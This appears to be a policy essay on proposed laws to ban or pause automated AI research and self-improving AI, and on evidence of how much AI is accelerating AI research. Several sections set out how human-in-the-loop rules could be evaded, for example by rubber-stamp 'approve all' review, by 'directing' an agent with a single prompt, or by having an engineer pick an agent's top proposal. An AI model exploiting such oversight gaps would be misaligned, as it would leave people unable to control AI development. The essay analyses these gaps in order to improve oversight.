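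The pause is the measure most likely to stop automated research soon, but its scope depends on what counts as "advanced" development. The sponsors' list gives no compute or performance threshold, so that depends on the bill's detailed definitions. If they cover only the training of the largest models, agents could keep experimenting on small ones throughout the pause. Human researchers would also have to stop if the definitions cover everything a frontier developer does to improve its models.

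After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). But a company can use a model for research in its own laboratory without releasing it. The department's rules would determine whether automated research could resume there, and a president who favours faster development could appoint people to write lenient ones. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". The bill provides for expert advisers, who might restrain such a department but could not replace it.

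The bill's prison terms apply to anyone who violates or tries to circumvent the bans and pauses, and its sponsors compare these terms with the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", under which the government could force them to dissolve permanently.

The bill has some support inside the industry. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it, as did Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, in a personal capacity. But Republicans controlled Congress when its sponsors introduced it, and the Los Angeles Times reported that it was unlikely to pass. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary. A milder bill by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have a federal standards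 body publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely, according to Common Dreams.

### The proposals side by side

The table uses the sponsors' own summaries or press reports where a proposal is a bill or a public call.

| Proposal | Forbidden act | Autonomy needed for a breach | Role left to people, and exceptions | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's draft, 2023 | Systems above 10²⁴ FLOP; human-level AI; superintelligence | None | Research of any kind, within the limits on systems | None set | Draft treaty |
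| Beijing statement, 2024 | AI able to copy or improve itself | AI acts without human approval and assistance | People approve and assist | None | Scientists' statement |
| ControlAI's plan (2024) and UK draft (2026) | AI improving AI; in the draft, automated AI research and superintelligence | AI does the research | People may do AI research, short of superintelligence | Up to life in prison in the draft | Campaign proposals |
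| MIRI's Article VIII | Banned Research, chosen from five restricted categories | None | Controlled Research under monitoring; prompting falls outside the restriction on methods | Left to each country | Draft treaty |
| Bengio's call, 2026 | Developing more capable successors beyond meaningful oversight | Full | Any work that keeps people in the loop | None | Public call |
| Türk's letter, September 2026 | Nothing; companies should "limit" self-improvement | Unspecified | Use within the limit; full use once research makes it safe | None | Request to companies |
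| Future of Life Institute, September and November 2026 | First a limit on self-improvement, then a stop | Unspecified | Unspecified | None | Public demands |
| Sanders and Casar's Act, 2026 | Superintelligence; for a time, advanced AI development | None | Work that is not "advanced"; later, work the new department allows | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of companies | Introduced on 23 September |
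| Khanna's Act, 2026 | Self-improving AI, until safeguards exist | No human input | Improvement with human input | Criminal, for disabling safeguards or unauthorised deployment | Announced on 28 September |

Suppose a graduate student, working without AI, finds a training method that halves the cost of a frontier model. At a large company, a group of AI agents finds the same method while an engineer supervises them, helps when they get stuck and approves the result. Bengio's ban and the Beijing statement would allow both. ControlAI's draft would allow the student's work but would probably make the company's a crime. Article VIII would restrict both equally. Sanders and Casar's pause would apply to any work that counts as advanced AI development, whether or not agents did some of it.

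Proposals that only require a human in the loop would barely slow automated AI research. If the agents take five hours to design and run each experiment, and an engineer takes ten minutes to approve the next one, the approval makes each round about 3% longer. The engineer might still catch a dangerous experiment if they understand what the agents propose, but a 3% delay would do little to address the concern that automated research would bring superintelligence too soon. A law meant to slow the research would have to reserve a substantial part of it for people, and define that part clearly enough for a court to tell whether people had done it.

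## Can the forbidden activity be defined precisely?

A law could define automated AI research by how closely people supervise it, how much of the work AI does, how much it speeds up AI progress, its subject, or how much computing power it uses. The speed-up is closest to what supporters of a ban fear, but courts would struggle to measure it. Computing power is much easier to count, but the dangerous amount changes as methods improve. None of these definitions works well alone. The most promising approach combines the subject of the research with the computing power spent on it.

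### Five draft clauses

Here is how a legislature might write each definition. The wording and the numbers are illustrations and do not come from any bill.

1. Autonomy: "No developer may let an AI system run an experiment to improve AI unless a person has approved or directed that experiment."
2. Share: "No developer may have AI systems do more than half the work of developing a frontier model."
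3. Effect: "No developer may use AI in a way that doubles the pace of AI progress compared with a baseline period."
4. Subject: "No one may use AI to do research that improves the methods used to create frontier models."
5. Input: "No developer may spend more than 10²³ FLOP a month on experiments that an AI system chose."

The limit in the input clause is roughly the work that 100 H100 chips do in a month of training.

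Every clause also depends on the meaning of "AI system". Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that self-improving computer systems have existed for decades. One example is evolutionary computation, in which a program varies its candidate solutions and keeps the best. If "AI system" means any program that makes choices, the clauses cover tools that engineers used long before chatbots. If it means only general-purpose models and the agents built on them, a developer could still automate some research with a specialised program. The narrower meaning seems better for now, because general-purpose models have driven the changes in AI research since 2023.

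### Six boundary cases

Imagine that the developer of a frontier model does each of the following:

- An engineer asks a coding assistant to write part of a program that will test a new training method.
- A program searches for good hyperparameters, which are settings that developers fix before training, such as how large each correction to the model should be. The program tries many combinations and keeps the best.
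- A model writes worked solutions to mathematics problems, and the developer trains the next model on this synthetic data.
- An AI system improves a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip, so that training runs faster.
- An AI system works out the layout of a new AI chip.
- An agent proposes training experiments, runs them, and uses the results to choose the next ones.

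Developers already do versions of all six. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had sped up an important operation in training its Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Live Science describes a small research agent, A-Evolve-Training, tasked with improving a 30-billion-parameter language model. Over four rounds, it tested different training techniques, used the results to adjust later experiments, and modestly raised the model's scores.

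The table applies the broad meaning of "AI system", so that the search program counts as one.

| Case | Autonomy | Share | Effect | Subject | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | Allowed | Banned if lines of code measure work | Allowed until overall progress doubles | Banned | Allowed, since the engineer chose the experiment |
| Hyperparameter search | Banned unless a person approves or directs the trials | Allowed, as a small part of the work | Allowed, since the baseline already includes it | Unclear: it may improve one model without improving the method | Banned above the limit |
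| Synthetic data | Allowed if a person ordered it | Banned if words of training data measure work | Allowed until overall progress doubles | Allowed with an old recipe, banned when AI develops a new one | Allowed, since making data is not an experiment |
| Compiler optimisation | Allowed if a person approves the tests | Allowed | Allowed, since the gain is small | Unclear: a compiler serves many kinds of program | Allowed, since the tests need little computing power |
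| Chip layout | Allowed if a person approves the tests | Allowed, since it is not work on the model | Allowed, since any effect comes much later | Allowed unless "methods" includes hardware | Allowed |
| Research agent | Allowed once a person signs off | Allowed if people still do most of the developer's work | Allowed until overall progress doubles | Banned | Banned above the limit |

Supporters of a ban care most about the research agent, and only the subject clause forbids it outright. But that clause also forbids the coding assistant. This may be a mistake, depending on whether the use of AI tools in research run by people is the beginning of a feedback loop. According to CSET, some observers think it is, while others find it more mundane.

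Experts also classify some of the other cases differently. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a distinction by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy between weak and strong self-improvement. Weak self-improvement makes a system better within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns. His example is neural architecture search, in which a program looks for a good network design, and which is closely related to hyperparameter search. Strong self-improvement makes the system better at improving. A law could exempt the weak kind, but a research agent that tunes hyperparameters may later rewrite its own search method.

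Whether a ban would cover the use of synthetic data is just as contentious. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, separates limited self-refinement, which is already normal industrial practice, from open-ended recursive self-improvement. But *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists improvement through data as one of the mechanisms of recursive self-improvement. A court could find some support in these papers for ruling either way.

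### Approve all

The autonomy clause permits everything in the table as long as a person signs off. Suppose an agent proposes 200 small experiments each day, with a one-line summary of each, and an engineer clicks "approve all" every evening. The developer has obeyed the law because a person approved every experiment, even though reading each proposal for ten minutes would have taken the engineer more than 33 hours.

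The word "directed" weakens the clause further. Vincent Conitzer arguably directed the whole training of his small language model with a single prompt. A company could tell an agent to improve its next model, leave the agent alone for a month, and arguably still have directed the work.

Competition would push companies towards this kind of token approval. A professor interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expected companies to try to remove people from the research "by all means" once people became the bottleneck. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) describes a phase of full automation in which removing human oversight improves results. In that phase, a company that reviewed its experiments properly would fall behind a rival that approved them without review.

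Some human review is still thorough. According to Der Spiegel, Anthropic's developers have to check AI-written code line by line because the AI too often makes up something that does not work. But people check carefully partly because they keep finding mistakes. An engineer who has approved 5,000 good proposals in a row will probably read the next one less closely.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that a description of AI's role in research has to specify how much humans are involved and at which point. A stricter clause could require a person to choose the research question, approve each experiment, or decide which results go into the next frontier model. Requiring a person only for the last of these would be a small burden, but it would leave the experiments automated. Inspectors could also test whether reviewers are paying attention by slipping flawed proposals into their queues,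 much as airports insert fake images of weapons into luggage X-rays to test screeners.

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a Chinese paper from September 2026 by Duan and colleagues, offers a finer scale of autonomy that sorts self-improving systems into five levels. The paper had not been peer reviewed when Live Science covered it. At the lower levels, people lead most of the development. At the higher levels, the system increasingly finds its own weaknesses and decides how to address them, and eventually it improves the way it improves itself.

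A law could ban everything at or above a certain level, but legislators would have to choose the level carefully. *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, the paper on robot skills, places its method at the first three levels. A ban starting at Level 3 might therefore cover a robot that refines its skills.

A ban on Level 5 alone would also have to specify whether it covers "structural" or "effective" Level 5. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) attributes this distinction to Duan and colleagues. At the structural level, a system changes its own method of improvement, and later versions inherit and reuse the change. At the effective level, independent assessment on comparable budgets also shows that the successors are better. Inspectors could look for structural changes in a company's code and logs, but they would need controlled experiments to prove effectiveness. Duan and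 colleagues consider it an open question whether such gains reliably accumulate across generations.

### Half of what?

The share clause must specify how work is measured, because the choice of unit can determine whether a project is banned. Suppose a project has 100 tasks, of which AI completes 95 in ten hours and people complete five in forty hours. AI has done 95% of the tasks but accounts for 20% of the hours. If the developer switches to an AI that works twice as fast, AI's share of the hours falls to 11%. Under a limit on AI's share of hours, a developer could therefore comply by using a faster AI.

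Counting lines of code overstates AI's contribution. Field reports that Anthropic's engineers write eight times as many lines as they would without AI, but that Anthropic does not think they are eight times as productive. A better unit might be the time a person would have needed for each task, but someone would have to estimate that time for thousands of tasks, and only the company has the information to do it.

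Measuring AI's share of the ideas would come closer to what matters than measuring its share of the work, because the supply of human ideas still limits progress if people think of every improvement and AI only tests them. In an October 2026 RAND paper that proposes a taxonomy of activity relevant to recursive self-improvement, Sarma and colleagues find that AI companies do not systematically report how far improvements in their models come from AI-generated ideas. The companies do not systematically report AI's share of the work either, so a legislator who wrote "half" into the law today would be guessing how far developers already are from the limit.

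### Twice as fast as what?

AI companies already use definitions by effect in their own safety policies. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for automated research with two alternative tests. One, a test of ability, is met if Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive costs, which the policy defines as within a factor of five.

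The other test, which is about effect, requires Anthropic to observe or expect "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, compared with both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automated research and not from other causes, such as extra staff or chips. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

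If AI normally improves by a factor of *g* each year, doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain, because two years of progress fit into one and multiply to *g* × *g*. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much training compute in a year and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain would be 81-fold.

The test is therefore very sensitive to the baseline. Anthropic's ninefold gain is only an example, and an earlier version of its policy estimated the average from 2018 to 2024 at roughly 35-fold a year. On that baseline, doubling the rate would require a gain of more than 1,200-fold in a year. A 100-fold gain in a year would meet the threshold on the ninefold baseline but fall far short of it on the 35-fold one.

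Even the word "double" has caused confusion. The policy used to describe the threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic reworded this in April 2026 because readers could take it to mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) shows how much a speed-up can depend on what is counted. In its experiment, an automated search looked for small programs that matched a specification, and a checker either accepted each attempt or returned an example of where it failed. In the largest test, blind search needed 1,094 checks on average, while a search that learned from the failures needed about ten. The learning search was more than 100 times faster by that measure, but blind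 search could eventually solve every task that the learning search could. Lu also warns that computing does not fall in proportion to the number of checks, because the search still has to filter candidates before submitting them. A law that forbids "doubling the pace" would have to specify which of these measures counts.

Other companies draw the line elsewhere. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its highest level at fully automated AI research. Evidence of this could be a superhuman research agent, or progress fast enough to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time a comparable step took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has one threshold for AI progress that accelerates substantially beyond historical rates, and another for AI that can do all the work of any Google team focused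 on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

If automated research tripled the pace of progress, it would meet Anthropic's effect test but not OpenAI's. It would probably count as "substantial" for Google DeepMind. The ability tests also differ, since replacing any one team is easier than replacing an entire research staff.

These thresholds work better in a company's safety policy than they would in a criminal law. Anthropic can improve its security as a precaution if it decides that a doubling is plausible, but a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that automation caused the doubling, when the developer probably also bought more chips and hired more people that year. If several developers together doubled the pace of the whole field, each could blame the others.

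### Research with an expected result

The subject clause forbids research that improves methods, but nobody knows whether research will improve anything until it is finished. A workable law would have to forbid research that someone intends, or should expect, to improve methods.

US policy on gain-of-function research, which gives a virus or other organism new or stronger abilities, defines restricted experiments by their expected results. In 2014, the government paused new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. The pause also covered some work meant to help test treatments. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so researchers were adapting the virus to infect them, which made it more harmful in a mammal. The National Institutes of Health had to exempt some of this work within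 months.

Defining research by its expected results also leads to disputes afterwards. In research that the NIH funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, mice infected with an altered bat coronavirus became sicker than mice infected with the original. The NIH said in 2021 that this result was unexpected. Senator Rand Paul argued that the agency had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH's infectious disease institute, denied it. They disagreed partly about what the term covers, which a precise definition should prevent.

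The Wuhan grant also had a more concrete rule. If an altered virus grew more than ten times as much as the original, the researchers had to stop and report it. The NIH and the grant's holder, EcoHealth Alliance, later disagreed about whether EcoHealth had reported the mouse result in time. A law on AI could still use a similar numerical threshold. It might let agents look for small efficiencies but require the developer to stop and report any method that cuts the cost of training by more than 20%.

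An executive order of May 2025 covers research that either seeks or achieves certain outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, in an attempt to include unexpected results. The same wording in AI law could penalize developers for accidents. An agent repairing crashed training jobs might stumble on a setting that makes training 10% faster, and the developer would then have achieved a forbidden result without seeking it. Losing a grant over such an accident is harsh but bearable, while a prison sentence would be hard to defend.

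But expected results should be easier to establish in AI than in virology. Virologists usually want a treatment or a better understanding of a disease, and the more dangerous virus is a means or a side effect. An AI researcher who tests a new training method normally wants a more capable model and says so in the project proposal. It is harder to define which improvements count. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes recursive self-improvement as an AI system improving its "own architecture, training process, or underlying code" enough to become "meaningfully more capable". That would exclude chip layouts and most compilers, but a judge would again have to decide what counts as "meaningfully".

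### Counting the computing power

Large developers already have to divide their chips among teams, so they have good reason to record how much computing power each experiment uses. This makes the input clause the easiest of the five to check, at least for someone inside the company. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting of how much computing power goes to experiments directed by AI, so legislators would have to collect these figures before choosing a sensible limit.

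Research agents could still learn a lot from small models under a limit of 10²³ FLOP a month, even though that is a tenth of the 10²⁴ FLOP that the treaty drafts allow for a single training run. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every word fragment in the data. A model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion fragments needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the limit would allow more than 800 such models a month. If methods became twice as efficient, it would allow twice as many models of the same quality. The limit would therefore have to keep falling as methods improved, like Miotti's cap on training.

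The input clause also has a gap, because it covers only experiments that an AI system chose. A developer could have the agent rank ten proposals and ask an engineer to pick one. The engineer would nearly always pick the top proposal, but the experiment would not count towards the limit.

### The researchers' objection

Some people who do this research doubt that any precise line can work. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited. They found candidates through publications on self-improving AI, conference workshops and personal recommendations. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were at universities, and the rest were at other companies or non-profits.

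Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But they disagreed about whether governments should set red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments when someone crosses them. Even supporters saw problems. A forecasting researcher objected that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. For example, a benchmark score is easy to check, but a model could reach it without being much use for research.

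The sample was small and not random, and people who agree to such an interview may be unusually interested in the subject. The interviews also took place before the incidents and bills of 2026, which may have changed some minds. But the forecaster's argument does not depend on how many people share it, and the five clauses support it. "Doubling the pace of AI progress" describes the danger well, but it is very hard to prove that someone has done it. Compute is easy to count, but the significance of a figure such as 10²³ FLOP changes every year.

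Still, a precise legal limit can track a risk closely if people understand how the two are related, as they do with the alcohol limit for drivers. Legislators can only guess how computing power relates to an intelligence explosion, which is a reason to start with a rough number and revise it often. One interviewee at a frontier company seemed to want this when calling for "dynamic" governance, and warned that any threshold set early could look "pretty silly" later.

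Another interviewee, who had left a frontier company, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule gives the wrong result in some cases, but a company cannot negotiate an exception to it. Five participants clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. These reports would supply the figures that the share and input clauses lack, so a government could require reports first and set limits later, if it believes it has time.

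### A combined clause

Legislators could avoid some of these problems by combining definitions. A clause might read: "No developer may use more than 10²³ FLOP a month on experiments in how to train general-purpose AI if a general-purpose AI system proposed or chose the experiments, whether or not a person approved them."

This clause would forbid the research agent above the limit, even if a person clicked "approve all". It would allow the coding assistant, because the engineer thought of the experiment, and ordinary hyperparameter search, because the search program is not a general-purpose AI system. It would also allow synthetic data made with an old recipe, the compiler optimisation and the chip layout, although all three could still speed up AI progress.

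Without the word "proposed", a developer could keep using any number of AI-generated ideas by having an engineer pick the agent's preferred option from a list. But the word would also cover an engineer who asks a chatbot for ideas and likes one of them. A prosecutor would have to find out whose idea an experiment was, and an engineer who had spent the afternoon discussing the problem with an AI might not know.

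## How much is AI speeding up AI research?

According to METR, an outside evaluator that spent eleven weeks in Anthropic, the company's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Both figures could be right because they measure different things. A task speed-up is how many times faster one person or team finishes a given task with AI help. An acceleration factor is how many times faster AI capabilities as a whole improve than in a stated earlier period. Supporters of a ban worry about acceleration, but most published figures are task speed-ups or measures of how much work AI does.

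### From a faster task to faster progress

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours and AI makes half of the work 12 times faster. Those 50 hours shrink to a little over four, but the other 50 remain, so the project takes about 54 hours. The whole goes only about 1.85 times faster. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would go only twice as fast.

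Amdahl's law also explains why AlphaEvolve's 23% speed-up of one operation cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%.

The overall speedup grows quickly as AI takes over more of the work. If AI made 80% of a project 12 times faster, the whole project would go 3.75 times faster, and at 95% it would go 7.7 times faster. So a large speedup can follow a modest one even if AI gets no faster at the tasks it already does.

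Faster research also speeds up overall AI progress by a smaller factor, because progress comes partly from bigger training runs. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, compute and methods each contribute a threefold gain, for a ninefold total. If AI doubled the pace of research on methods while compute grew as before, methods would become nine times as efficient and the total gain would be 27-fold, equal to one and a half years of normal progress. To make two years of progress in one year with the same growth in compute, the developer would have to triple the pace of its research on methods.

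This is one reason METR thought beforehand that a marked acceleration at Anthropic was unlikely. Another is that each improvement in methods tends to be harder to find than the last.

### Asking the people who use it

The simplest way to measure a task speed-up is to ask people how much faster they work, but their answers can be very wrong. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a 2025 experiment in which METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of them an hour or two long, and estimated how long each would take. METR then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it, but believed that it had made them 20% more productive.

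Random assignment makes this study strong evidence about the developers and tools it tested. But the developers were working on mature projects they already knew well, where help from a tool without that knowledge may be worth little, and the tools were those of early 2025. The result is poor evidence about how much AI speeds up work at a frontier company in late 2026. The finding that developers misjudged their own speed should hold up better, because newer tools don't obviously make people better at judging it.

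METR tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools. A progress report from February (METR, 2026) described new data suggesting that AI was now speeding developers up, but selection had made the experiment unreliable. Developers who get a lot of help from AI have good reason to avoid a study that might take it away, or to keep the tasks where it helps most out of the study. The remaining tasks are those where AI helps least, so the experiment underestimates the benefit. A fair comparison without AI becomes harder to find as AI becomes more useful.

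METR also surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI around March 2026. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the median respondent reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The survey asked about speed and value separately because people may use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before. For example, an engineer who makes charts ten times faster, and so makes ten times as many, is not ten times as useful. METR (2026) considers such surveys useful because they are cheap and can address otherwise intractable questions, but flawed, mainly because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

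Anthropic has also relied on its own staff's answers. Its February 2026 judgement about the risk from automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The company later reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain from its Mythos model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if every technical employee could instead do all their work, including thinking, writing and meetings, four times as fast. The essay calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

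By October the self-reports were three times as high. The Indian Express reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, double what staff had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. The figures come from interviews and informal Slack polls. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not add up to an equal gain for the company.

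It is hard to infer the company's overall speed-up from the polls because, by Amdahl's law, it depends on how much of the work is accelerated. A twelvefold gain on 20% of the work would raise the overall pace by only about a fifth, while the same gain on 55% would double it and on 80% would nearly quadruple it. The doubling in self-reported gains since Mythos 5 may also have had little effect on the overall pace. If the gain applies to half the work, going from six times as fast to 12 raises the overall speed-up only from 1.7 to 1.85.

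### Counting what AI does

Companies can measure AI's output directly instead of asking people for their opinions. According to Anthropic's figures for spring 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May and succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also regularly tests how much its new models can speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Tom's Hardware points out that all these figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

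None of these figures measures how much AI is speeding up AI research overall. The training-code test measures skill at one kind of task, and companies have usually already removed much of the easy waste from their real training code. The share of code written by AI is already close to its maximum, so it could barely change while AI took over the rest of the research.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index grades Claude's part in each research task, including tasks other than coding. The share of tasks that Claude led rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, so errors in the models' judgement could affect the result. It is also hard to convert the index into a speedup. If Claude did that 26% instantly and helped with nothing else, research would go about 1.35 times faster. But Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, and it may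 be slower than a person at some of the tasks it leads.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. The system could therefore save researchers a lot of time or fairly little, depending on how long the interventions took.

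Judgement is the hardest part to measure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports the test on unpublished papers that Salvaggio describes. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions of two papers, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one of the two tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the models were older than the ones Anthropic was using internally by October. Still, the result fits the pattern in which AI speeds up the engineering and people remain the bottleneck in deciding what to try next.

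### METR's estimate

METR avoided some of these problems by measuring how fast the models themselves improved. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the study. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

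The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. The index estimates each test's difficulty from how well different models do on it, and each model's capability from its results on tests of known difficulty. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by the statistical consultant abstatisticalconsulting, explains that Anthropic's version uses the same method but adds the company's internal tests.

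METR found that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On this measure, Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

METR's estimate relies partly on models that the public has not seen. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents it publishes with new models, had given lower figures of at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher than the Haiku one because it includes the unreleased models. The unreleased models also don't fit a pattern of steady progress with a single jump at Mythos, which someone looking only at public models could see, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating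 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes that METR chose the right way to analyse the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. METR offers two possible explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models are, so combining them could hide a real acceleration.

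The tests behind the index can also change. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, by abstatisticalconsulting, notes that Anthropic calculated Claude Opus 4.8's score from 11 tests instead of the 25 it had used for earlier launches. With fewer tests, each one affects the score more.

Public data on the whole field show no comparable change. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen at a steady rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024. In May 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might be driving an acceleration but that it was too early to tell. Epoch's finding doesn't contradict METR's result. The top score reflects whichever company is ahead and excludes unreleased models, so Anthropic could speed up a good deal before the trend changed. But without a similar change in the public data, the evidence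 for a doubling comes from one company, and mostly from inside it.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It thought that other causes had probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and that AI's contribution had grown since. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. 80,000 Hours explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it had lasted.

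If the contributions simply add up, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which is about 80% of the speed-up but not of the research itself. Without AI, Anthropic would then have been progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. A company could therefore truthfully report a speed-up of 1.9 or 1.6 for the same month, depending on whether it compared itself with its own past or with itself without AI.

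The 80% figure is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, as 80,000 Hours notes. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, and it would also arise whenever a regulator wanted to publish the evidence for a decision.

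METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration, because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check or because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It also says the estimate could be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen further and the index has sometimes understated how much models improved in real use. METR's staff still disagreed with each other after seeing the unredacted evidence, though most of those on the project settled on a doubling.

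According to thezvi, the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Evaluators who report a larger speed-up than they expected are somewhat more credible than evaluators who find what they predicted. But Anthropic had partly selected the data they used, since it withheld a few items as too sensitive to share even with METR.

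### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. On that estimate, it was still below the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic had become less confident in that judgement because models had begun to score so well on its most concrete tests that the tests no longer registered improvements.

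Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the private version of the report gave a central estimate of the acceleration just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

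METR published that criticism in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the same day as its main report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic came closer to agreeing in early November, when it told prospective investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already met it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she reads METR's report as showing both things the policy requires, a doubled rate of progress and a plausible link to automated research.

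The link to automated research is easier to establish, since METR thinks AI is the main cause and the policy requires only a plausible link. Whether the rate has doubled depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with March 2024 to October 2025, a period it suspects may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic had earlier sustained a faster rate without much help from AI, that rate would be the right baseline, and recent progress would fall further short of doubling it. METR's figure also covers only well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities.

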